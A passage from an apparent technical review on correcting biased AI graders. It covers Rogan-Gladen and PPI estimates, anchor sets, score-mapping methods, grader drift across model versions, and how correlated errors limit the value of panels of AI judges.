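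Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation where half of the target items were good and the share of good anchors varied from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout, but PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed. This matters because human marking is slow, and organisations often reuse an old anchor set on new work of a different quality.

However, Rogan-Gladen assumes that the grader treats good and bad items the same way in both populations, which can easily be false. The hypothetical graders described earlier fail 90% of weak essays but only 5% of mediocre ones, when a teacher would fail both. If the bad anchors are half weak and half mediocre, the estimated specificity is 0.475. In a new batch where 80% of the bad essays are mediocre, the true specificity would be 0.22.

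An analyst who knows which feature affects the grader can partly solve the problem by correcting each group separately. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates for short and long answers separately, correcting each pass rate, and then averaging. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another method that includes the grader's error rates in the estimation and can let them vary between kinds of output. Each extra group needs enough good and bad anchors of its own.

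### Reusing anchors to compare models

Developers often want to know which of two models gives better answers. It is tempting to have people mark one model's answers, estimate the grader's error rates from them, and use those rates for both models. When the same rates apply to both, the specificity cancels out and the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference is

(raw rate of model A − raw rate of model B) / *J*

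*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong if one model's answers are easier for the grader to judge. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human marks, so the true accuracy was known. A third of the questions served as anchors.

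The table gives the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen 2.5, in percentage points. The "shared" column uses anchors from Qwen only. The separate Rogan-Gladen estimates use twice as many labels, while the PPI++ estimates split the original number of labels between the two models.

| Subject and grader | True | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
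| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction gave it a much lower score. With Mistral Large as the grader, the 95% interval for Gemma's score minus Qwen's ran from −49 to −19 points, so a developer would have been confident that the wrong model was better. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. This gap had already reversed the sign of the raw difference, and dividing by Qwen's *J* of 0.38 more than doubled the error.

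Fiedler derives the bias that sharing introduces. If model A's true accuracy is *t* and the anchors come from model B, the estimate for A is off by

[*t* × (*Se*ᴬ − *Se*ᴮ) − (1 − *t*) × (*Sp*ᴬ − *Sp*ᴮ)] / *J*ᴮ

For Gemma 3 in biology, with Mistral Large as the grader, this is about −46 points. The actual error was −52 points (an estimate of 24% against a true accuracy of 77%), so the mismatch between the two models explains most of it.

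Separate anchors prevented the confident wrong sign, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead by about ten points. In biology, three of its four intervals excluded the true difference, including both intervals based on twice as many labels. In maths, PPI++ was close to the true difference.

PPI++ is less precise when its anchors come from another model. If they come from model B, the difference between the raw rates of models A and B is *J* times the true difference, so the estimate for model A is unbiased only when *λ* = 1/*J*. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this *λ* is exactly the Rogan-Gladen formula.

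Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. In biology the problem was clear from these figures, since Gemma's *J* was 0.09 with Mistral Large as the grader and 0.18 with the other grader, far below Qwen's. In maths there was no clear warning because the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still wrongly put Gemma behind with apparent confidence. The check also requires marked answers from both models, which reduces the labelling saved by sharing a correction.

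This evidence comes from two small models and a few subjects, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often. PPI++ did better on the law questions. Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma's answers although only 33% were correct, and its *J* was 0.14. PPI++ estimated the accuracy at 37%, with an interval of 29% to 45%.

### The limit on saving human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how much human marking an AI grader can save at best. They measure the saving by how many human labels it would take to reach the same precision without the AI. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the number of labels can fall by at most a factor of

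1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. PPI++ gets close to this limit when there are many AI-marked items. In the earlier table, *ρ*² is 0.375 for the better grader, so the factor is 1.6 and 200 anchors are worth 320 human labels alone. For the weaker grader the factor is 1.1.

Their main theorem concerns graders that are no more capable than the model they grade. If the grader agrees with the human verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5. The factor is therefore at most two, so the AI grader saves at most half the human labels, however many items it marks.

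The theorem applies only to verdicts with two possible values and to unbiased estimates of an average. Dorner and colleagues also assume that the anchors are an independent random sample, not chosen adaptively, and that the method treats the grader as a black box, without modelling how its errors depend on the question. If the grader gives a probability instead of a verdict, a similar limit holds for PPI++, but they did not prove it for every unbiased method.

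Comparing the grader with the model makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. On a question with two options, for instance, a grader that checks answers against its own grades correctly exactly as often as it answers correctly. Dorner and colleagues show how badly such a grader can do without a correction. Suppose each evaluated model correctly answers every question the grader does, plus some others. The grader marks those additional correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, so the best model gets the lowest raw score.

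High agreement with humans doesn't guarantee a large saving either. The typical grader in the Singapore study would agree with the human label about 91% of the time, slightly below the share of feedback that was valid (92.5%). That meets the theorem's condition, but the factor is only 1.06, so the grader would save about 6% of the human labels.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible factor also stayed below two, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each rarely saved more than half the labels for the strongest models.

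The limit is higher when the grader is better at judging than the evaluated model is at the task. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles to four. Newer graders can reach such levels on some work. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a *J* of about 0.89 on research reports in Peng and colleagues' tests. If half the reports were good and its two error rates were equal, the factor would be about five, and 200 anchors would be worth roughly 1,000 human labels. The savings in human labels are therefore likely to be largest on tasks where checking is easy and smallest in evaluations of new models that may be better than any available grader.

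### Choosing and marking the anchors

All of these corrections use the anchors to estimate the grader's errors on items that no human has marked, so the analyst must know how the anchors relate to the target items. It is safest to draw the anchors at random from the target items. The same grader and prompt must also be used for both, since an updated model can have different error rates.

A random sample may contain too little bad work to estimate specificity. If 7.5% of the items are bad, as in the Singapore study, 200 random anchors would include only about 15 bad ones. An estimated specificity of 0.25 would have a margin of error of 22 points. People would have to mark more than 1,300 randomly sampled items to find 100 bad ones.

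Looking for bad work only among the items that the grader failed is quicker, but it ruins the estimate, because every bad item found that way is one the grader caught, and the grader's specificity would appear to be 100%. The sample must also include items that the grader passed, and the analyst must record each item's chance of selection. Chen and colleagues' general formula then divides each anchor's contribution by that chance, so an anchor from a group sampled at one in ten counts ten times as much as one from a group in which people marked every item.

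The human marks need to be reliable too, because the correction treats them as the truth. If the human markers are lenient, PPI will reproduce their leniency. Even careless mistakes with no overall direction can bias a pass rate. Suppose the markers mislabel 5% of good items and 5% of bad ones, and the true rate is still 72.7%. With random anchors, PPI would give 70.5%, the share these markers would pass. With 100 anchors labelled good and 100 labelled bad, from a pool that is half good, Rogan-Gladen would give 75.3%, because the mislabelled anchors make the grader look less accurate than it is. More anchors from the same markers would narrow the interval around the wrong figure, so it can be better to spend part of the budget on a second person to mark the same items.

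## How are individual scores corrected, and how long does a correction last?

Most individual scores can be wrong even when the class average is correct. Correcting individual scores requires a map, which is a rule for converting each raw AI score into an estimate of the score a human would give. An analyst fits the map on an anchor set of human-scored work and applies it to work that no human has scored.

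### From an offset to a curve

The simplest map subtracts an offset, which is enough if the grader makes the same error on every essay.

A line can also undo scale compression. Suppose a grader gives 8 out of 20 to an essay worth 4, and 12 to an essay worth 16. The line 10 + 3 × (AI mark − 10) converts the 8 to 4 and the 12 to 16. But real scores are noisy, and an AI mark of 12 may belong to an average essay that the grader happened to score too high. The line with the smallest squared error is therefore flatter. Its slope is the correlation between human and AI marks, multiplied by the spread of the human marks and divided by the spread of the AI marks.

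Percentile matching replaces each AI score with the human score at the same percentile, so the corrected scores follow the human distribution. For example, an essay at the AI's 90th percentile gets the mark at the humans' 90th percentile. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) uses percentile matching as a last step, after a regression has combined a grader's sub-scores into one number.

A fitted curve can bend to follow the anchors. Isotonic regression, a common choice, assumes only that a higher AI score never corresponds to a lower human one. It starts with the average human mark at each AI score and merges neighbouring averages that are in the wrong order. If the anchors with an AI score of 6 have an average human mark of 11, and an equal number with an AI score of 7 average 10, both scores map to 10.5. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that with this method, the average corrected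 score on the anchors exactly equals their average human mark. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) also describes Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve by estimating only two numbers.

With a grader that is better than chance, none of these maps can put one essay above another that the grader scored higher.

### A test on held-out essays

Sunkavalli tried three of these maps on the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. In each of 200 random splits, Sunkavalli fitted the maps to a few human-scored essays, then corrected the AI scores of 400 others. The errors below are averages over the 12 AI graders.

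| Correction | Anchors | Typical error on one essay (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Line | 100 | 154 |
| Percentile matching | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors give nearly all the improvement that an offset can provide. If *s* is the error that would remain with a perfectly known offset, estimating the offset from *n* anchors gives an error of about *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*). Setting *s* to 159 reproduces all three offset figures in the table, so even a thousand anchors would lower the error by only about 3 points compared with 30. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays.

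The line's 6-point advantage over the offset is too small to distinguish from chance. Percentile matching did worse than both, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting, but more anchors would probably not help much. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 and an average correlation of about 0.51 with the AI scores. The best possible line therefore leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.51²), or about 155. Percentile matching aims to give the AI scores the same spread as the human scores, which leaves an error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.51)), or about 178, however many anchors there are.

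The line gives smaller errors on individual essays because it pulls every score towards the average. Its corrected scores would have a standard deviation of only about 92, so very few essays would get a top mark. Percentile matching is better if a school needs a realistic share of top marks and can accept larger errors on individual essays.

A line also needs more anchors than an offset. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested line corrections on graders with several rubrics and found no reliable benefit below about 40 anchors per rubric. In that study, showing the grader the same human-rated items as examples in its prompt worked better. But Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt did poorly compared with statistical correction on their data.

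### What correction does at a pass mark

Amazon's Nova Lite scored the Brazilian essays 148 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an offset correction based on 100 anchors, 10% were wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed. The line correction gave the same figures, and percentile matching gave 14% for each.

The results are so similar because any map that preserves the ranking has the same effect as moving the pass mark. For example, adding 148 points to every score is the same as lowering Nova Lite's pass mark from 600 to 452. Lowering it further would reduce wrongful fails but increase wrongful passes. An exam board can choose the balance between these errors, but to reduce both it needs a grader that ranks the essays better or a correction that uses more information than the score.

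Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 graders should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after correction. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the human scores. On one set of English essays, with a second trained human as the reference, the uncorrected AI graders wrongly failed 11% to 86% of the essays (median 66%), while the first human wrongly failed 4%. These correction tests are all exploratory because Sunkavalli added them after the pre-registered study.

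### A line compared with a flexible flow

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked when it is worth modelling a curved relationship between a grader's scores and human marks instead of a straight line. Morandi used 1,700 chatbot answers, with GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 in place of human marks, and simulated the biased grader too. The simulated grader scored about 0.7 points too low and gave extra credit to some wordy answers. Its scores also followed an S-shaped curve relative to GPT-4's ratings, which no straight line can fit.

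One correction was a Bayesian linear regression. It starts from a weak assumption that the grader is roughly right, with an offset near zero and a slope near one, which the anchors can override.

The other was a flow, which uses a small neural network to set a speed at every point on the scale. Each raw score moves along the scale at those speeds for a fixed time, and its final position is the corrected score. Training adjusts the network until the anchors stop close to their reference scores. In theory, two scores moving along the same scale can't overtake each other, so the flow also preserves the ranking.

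| Correction | Anchors | Error in the average | Average error per answer | Mismatch between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The last column is a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

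With 100 anchors, the flow was slightly more accurate than the line on single answers but reproduced the distribution less well. Increasing the number of anchors to 1,500 didn't change the line's error per answer, but it reduced the flow's to 11% below the line's.

That small advantage at 100 anchors could be luck. When Morandi repeated the line's test with 50 random draws, its error had a standard deviation of 0.023, more than the 0.016 gap between the two methods. Morandi ran the flow only once at each size.

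The simulation also favours flexible methods, because Morandi deliberately built a bend into the grader's scores that a straight line can't fit. The simulated grader's raw scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference, compared with about 0.5 for the graders of the Brazilian essays. With as much disagreement about individual essays as in the Brazilian data, a modest bend would be hard to detect and would matter less. The comparison did not include isotonic regression, which can also fit a bend and is much simpler than a flow.

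Morandi recommends starting with a line, checking whether its errors follow a curve, and collecting 1,000 or more anchors only if the errors do. A slope close to zero is a warning that the AI's scores are only weakly related to quality, and the line will then give nearly every answer the same mark. Morandi suggests checking the grader's prompt when the slope may be below 0.3.

### Leniency that depends on the work

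If an AI grader overrates long essays, the formula that corrects its scores needs to include essay length as well as the score. Comparing the AI's scores with human marks on long and short anchor essays can show how much of a long essay's advantage is bias, which can't be determined from the AI's scores alone.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, provide a general set of regressions for this. The basic model is

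underlying score = overall level + grader + author + question + slope × length

"Author" here usually means the language model that wrote the answer. Estimated cut points, similar to the thresholds in the Rasch model, turn the underlying score into marks from 1 to 10. A term for each combination of grader and author can show whether a grader favours its own model family. A separate slope for answer length for each grader shows whether the AI rewards length more than people do.

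The models are Bayesian, so they give a range of plausible values for every effect. They also pool information across graders of the same type, which helps when some people have marked only a few answers.

Once the model is fitted, an analyst can remove the graders' severity and simulate the scores again. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, the agreement statistic was below zero before this step and substantially higher after it. The graders had mostly disagreed about how strict to be, which a correction can fix. All the examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in practice. The 2026 conference version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also uses simulated examples.

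Maia Polo and colleagues fitted a similar regression to real human ratings, starting with 47 features such as length, sentiment and formatting. After accounting for the other features, all six AI graders gave longer answers lower scores than people did. This held for 2,780 responses to varied tasks and for about 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The graders also gave more credit for bold text and less for creativity than people did. The differences were not statistically significant on technical questions, although splitting the data left fewer comparisons to detect them.

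The result for length contradicts the usual assumption that AI graders overrate long answers. In the experiments in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, however, adding length to the correction improved the ranking, which the paper attributes to graders favouring long answers. Because the results differ, subtracting a standard length penalty could move the scores further from human judgement. Estimating the penalty from human marks on the same kind of work is safer.

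With 20 to 320 human labels, Maia Polo and colleagues made the graders' predictions more accurate using a simple correction without features. Adding features brought smaller gains. Their regression can give misleading results if it omits an important feature or assumes the wrong form of relationship.

### The Singapore regression

Jain and colleagues used regression to correct each author's pass rate instead of single verdicts. Their 14 models had all judged one another's feedback, giving 196 pass rates. The regression uses the Rogan-Gladen equation to relate each pass rate to the author's true share of valid feedback and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It has 42 unknowns, one for each author and two for each grader. The software searches for values that reproduce the 196 pass rates, and a penalty keeps the estimates close to the human figures where those exist.

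Without any human labels, the largest error among the six authors with known answers was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for all of one author's feedback, the regression did as well as the best voting rule, and with labels for five authors, the error fell to 1.2 points.

Part of that improvement comes from the way the test works. With no labelled authors, the figure is the largest of six errors, whereas with five, only one author is left to test, so the figure is the average error on that author. The true shares are also close together, from 86.5% to 95.4%. Without any AI grader, guessing that each author matches the average of the other five would give an error of about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error.

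The labels also took a lot of human work, about 200 hours to annotate five of the models. The regression assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every author, which was badly wrong for the two small models in Fiedler's biology test.

### Correcting many groups at once

A regression can correct only for features that someone has listed, whereas multicalibration can search for groups of items on which the grader is wrong. When a calibrated grader is 80% confident in the first answer of a pair, people prefer that answer 80% of the time. A grader is multicalibrated if this also holds within many overlapping groups, such as pairs where the first answer is longer or comes from the grader's own model family.

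Suppose people choose the first answer only 65% of the time when it is longer and the grader is 80% confident in it. The algorithm lowers the confidence for those pairs by 15 points. Some of those pairs also belong to other groups, where the change may have created a new gap between the grader's confidence and people's choices, so the algorithm checks every group again and repeats until all the remaining gaps are small.

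*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies this to pairwise verdicts. Its method, CallM, describes each pair by the grader's confidence and the difference between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. The algorithm looks for groups in these numbers, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. The embeddings can come from any suitable model, and CallM needs no access to the grader's internals.

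The main tests used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, on five collections of paired answers. CallM reduced calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on answer order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best rival methods achieved 36%, 22% and 31%. Some rivals use no human labels, which gives CallM an advantage, but CallM also beat methods that use labels to apply one correction to all pairs.

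CallM also changed some of the verdicts, and accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. On PKU, a set of safety-related questions, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. Giving the algorithm the names of the three known biases reduced the errors further on every collection, and the errors for length fell by another 32% on average.

CallM works best with a lot of data. Each test used four-fifths of a collection for calibration, which came to between about 570 and about 59,000 labelled pairs. The remaining error for answer order was 2.8% on the largest collection and 13.4% on the smallest. CallM can miss a bias that the embeddings don't capture, and its guarantees are weak for rare groups. Like the corrections for averages, it reproduces any bias in the human labels. The published version handles only comparisons between two answers, so it can't yet correct essay marks.

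### When most work gets the top score

Suppose a grader gives 5 out of 5 to 80 essays in a class of 100. Human marks for those 80 range from 2 to 5 and average 3.9. The most accurate map turns every 5 into 3.9, which corrects the class average but gives the best and worst of the 80 the same mark. No map from the score alone can recover the differences lost to this ceiling effect, and more anchors would only make the 3.9 more precise.

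Some AI graders come close to this. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models scored most candidate solutions to research-level maths problems near 10 out of 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to 500 difficult prompts on a scale of 0 to 5, and the average was equivalent to 97.4 out of 100.

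Changing the scale moves the scores but doesn't necessarily restore the differences between them. Converted to a 100-point scale, the same answers averaged 93.3 when graded from 0 to 10 and 88.3 when graded from 0.3 to 0.7. Across 12 alternative scales and six benchmarks, 14% of the scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100. A correction fitted on one scale may therefore be wrong on another, even if both are converted to percentages.

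A correction that raises scores can also compress them near the top of the scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct three AI graders that were stricter than a panel of medical experts. The corrected averages matched the panel's, but the maximum was still 5, so the raised scores covered a narrower range.

The model's probabilities sometimes still contain the missing information. A grader might have a 95% probability of giving one essay a 5 and a 60% probability of giving another a 5, and most single calls would return a 5 for both. Maia Polo and colleagues read these probabilities directly from some models and estimated them from 50 calls for others, then applied their correction to the result. Using the probabilities can't help if the grader is certain to give both essays a 5.

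### When a correction expires

Companies often replace their models, which can make a correction outdated. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
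| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Some made grading stricter and others made it more lenient, even within the Sonnet family, so an old correction can do harm. Nova Lite's scores need 148 points added, but Nova 2 Lite's need only 23. A school that upgraded without updating the correction would therefore turn a grader that is 23 points too strict into one that is 125 points too lenient. After a move from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, a new class would score 133 points lower than the previous one, even if the students were equally good.

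The school can catch most changes of this size by keeping a fixed set of essays, having both versions score them, and testing whether the average difference is zero. The test compares each essay with itself, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. With 20 essays, the standard error was between about 11 and 23 points, depending on the pair of models, which was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus models took about 100 essays.

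The check gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a school that ran it every week would get two or three a year. Monitoring agreement with human scores instead is less sensitive. With 20 essays, this method detected the 133-point change only 77% of the time, and it doesn't show the size or direction of the change.

The check needs no human marks, but if the essays in the set already have them, the school can also use the new scores to fit a new correction. In Sunkavalli's simulation, fitting a separate correction for each version on 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, and 95% of single attempts came within 13 points. Saving the old scores is important because the provider may withdraw the old version, as happened to Sonnet 4 during the study.

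Changing a grader's instructions can matter as much as changing its model. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same essays, some graders' severity changed by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or about 140 points.

A fixed set of essays can't reveal a change in the work students submit, such as longer essays or answers to a new kind of question. To check whether the correction still fits, the school needs human marks on a fresh sample.

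## How should a panel of AI graders be put together?

The organiser of a panel has to decide which graders mark which essays before choosing how to combine their scores. Suppose grader A marks essays 1 to 50 and averages 14 out of 20, while grader B marks essays 51 to 100 and averages 12. B may be stricter, or B's essays may be weaker, and the marks alone can't show which.

### Linking graders who mark different essays

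Having graders mark some of the same essays separates differences in their severity from differences in essay quality. If A and B both mark ten extra essays and B's marks average 1.5 lower, about 1.5 of the 2-mark gap is due to severity and the rest to quality. If the difference between their marks has a standard deviation of 2 from one essay to the next, the estimate of the severity difference from ten shared essays has a standard error of 0.63, and halving that error takes 40 shared essays.

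Human exams often have very few links or none. In *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, Yeates and McCray (2024) studied practical exams for medical students, where each site has its own students and examiners. One way to connect the sites is to film a few students and ask examiners at every site to score the videos. Yeates and McCray simulated this for 60 students, 12 tasks and 48 examiners in four groups, using values from a real exam. They adjusted the scores with a Rasch model and compared the adjusted scores with the students' true scores.

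Weak links made the scores less accurate. When the sites were equally strict on average, adjusting with two videos per examiner increased the error by 13%, while adjusting with no videos increased it by 3%. Even with eight videos, adjustment did not improve the scores overall. Marks contain so much random error that two videos give a poor estimate of an examiner's severity, and the adjustment adds that error to the students' scores.

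Adjustment worked much better when one school really was stricter. In these simulations the stricter school also had better students, so the raw averages hid the difference in strictness. 80% of examiners took part, and each participant scored four videos.

| Difference in severity between schools (share of the scale) | Change in error after adjustment | Students whose scores became more accurate |
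|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2% | 49% |
| 5% | −17% | 59% |
| 10% | −44% | 75% |
| 20% | −71% | 92% |

Yeates and McCray suggest using adjusted scores only when the difference is around 10% to 20% of the scale.

If only one rater marks most students' work, it is best to have all raters also mark a shared set of work, called a linking set, according to DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*. The set can be small. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) had every rater of an English speaking test score the same six recordings, and found that fewer than six were enough to put all the raters on one scale. High-scoring recordings gave the most stable links and low-scoring ones the least. But Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, recommend a large set that covers the full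 range of scores.

A link that is good enough for scoring students may be too weak for measuring leniency. In simulations in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018), shrinking the linking set affected estimates of raters' severity more than estimates of students' ability. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) found a similar difference for group anchoring, which needs no shared work because it replaces the missing links with an assumption, for example that two raters' students are equally good on average. Group anchoring did about as well as partial links for students' scores, but its estimates of severity were less stable.

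### Having every grader mark everything

AI graders are usually cheap enough for every grader to mark every essay, which is called a fully crossed design. At the prices in Sunkavalli's audit, about 0.4 cents a call, five graders could mark 2,000 essays for about $40. In this design, the difference in severity between two graders is the difference between their average scores.

Some graders, such as a large model that has to read long transcripts, are too expensive for this. A linking set works well for them if the graders differ greatly in severity, as Sunkavalli's did. With the variances from that audit, the standard error of the estimated gap between two graders is about 1.15/√*m* times the typical gap, where *m* is the number of shared essays. With twenty shared essays, the standard error would be about a quarter of the typical gap.

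If several people mark an anchor set, they should all mark some of the same essays, even if an AI marks every essay. Casabianca and colleagues found that scores from an automated engine did not link human raters adequately, and that having two humans score each response linked them better.

### What averaging removes

Once the analyst has removed each grader's offset, the error of grader *j* on essay *i* has two parts:

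error = *s*ᵢ + *u*ᵢⱼ

The first part, *s*, is the same for every grader on the panel, and the second, *u*, is the grader's own. Averaging makes the individual errors partly cancel out but leaves the shared error as it was. If every grader has an error variance of *σ*² and any two graders' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *k* graders has an error variance of

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*]

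Only the second term shrinks as *k* grows. Suppose a single grader's typical error is 10 marks out of 100 and *ρ* is 0.4. The average of five graders then has a typical error of 7.2 marks, and the average of nine has 6.8. Adding more such graders could not bring the error below 6.3.

Dividing *σ*² by this variance gives the number of independent graders that would be equally precise, often called the number of effective votes:

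effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

This cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2.5 in the example. It also doesn't account for leniency that the whole panel shares, which averaging doesn't remove.

### How many effective votes real panels have

Kohli applied this formula to the nine models, from seven families, in the Dawid-Skene test described earlier. On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

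To show how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli measured each model's error rates on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated nine models that had those error rates but voted independently.

| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Actual majority vote | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% |
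| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best single model roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other tasks. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid-Skene, closed at most 11% of the gap between the last two columns. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of that gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Adding graders soon stopped helping. On MNLI, five models gave 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22. For six of the nine models, removing just that one made the majority vote slightly more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points.

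The correlation between two models' errors was only slightly lower when they came from different companies (0.39) than when they came from the same one (about 0.44). The three pairs with the most correlated errors were all from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

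Some of the shared errors may be a matter of opinion. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, even when the majority was narrow. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

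*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, from September 2026, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders (five small open-weight models, each with two prompts), which gives 3.51 effective votes. Leading commercial models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs of answers, but their error correlation was 0.56, which gives only 1.41 effective votes for the three models together.

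Treating a panel's votes as independent also makes comparisons between systems look too certain. In one test, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers, each with ten votes. The result was statistically significant 79% of the time when they counted the votes as 1,000 separate observations, and 52% of the time when they counted each pair once.

### The case for panels

A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. The table shows results from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* on the same 400 pairs.

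| Panel | Average member's accuracy | Majority vote | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 70.5% | 2.77 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% | 1.64 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 93.3% | 1.41 |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models | 78% | 91.5% | 3.83 |

All four panels were more accurate than their average member. The mixed panel gained the most because the mistakes of commercial models were nearly uncorrelated with those of open-weight models (0.07). It was still less accurate than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok, which had far fewer effective votes but much better members.

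The order was different on 300 pairs that tested judgements about safety. The mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%, while the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok got 68.0%, below its members' average of 71%. Effective votes are therefore a poor way to choose between panels unless the panels' members are about equally accurate.

In Kohli's MNLI test, the average panel member was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%. A developer with no labelled items to show which model was best would probably have done worse by picking one at random than by using the panel.

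Zhao and colleagues cite PoLL, a 2024 panel of three smaller models that agreed with human ratings better than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost. Kohli sees no contradiction here, since a panel can do better than a typical grader and still do worse than the best one.

### Modelling the causes of shared errors

An analyst can remove some shared errors, but only if the errors affect the graders to different degrees. Suppose one grader's score is quality plus 1.0 times length, and another's is quality plus 0.2 times length. The average of the two scores still increases with length, but 1.25 times the second score minus 0.25 times the first equals quality alone. To choose these weights, the analyst must know how strongly length affects each grader's score.

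CARE, the model from Zhao and colleagues, tries to learn the causes of shared error from the scores:

1. It measures how closely each pair of graders' scores are related after accounting for all the other graders.
2. It splits these relations into direct links between a few pairs of graders and a small number of hidden factors that affect many graders at once.
3. It identifies one factor as quality and gives more weight to the graders that reflect it most strongly.

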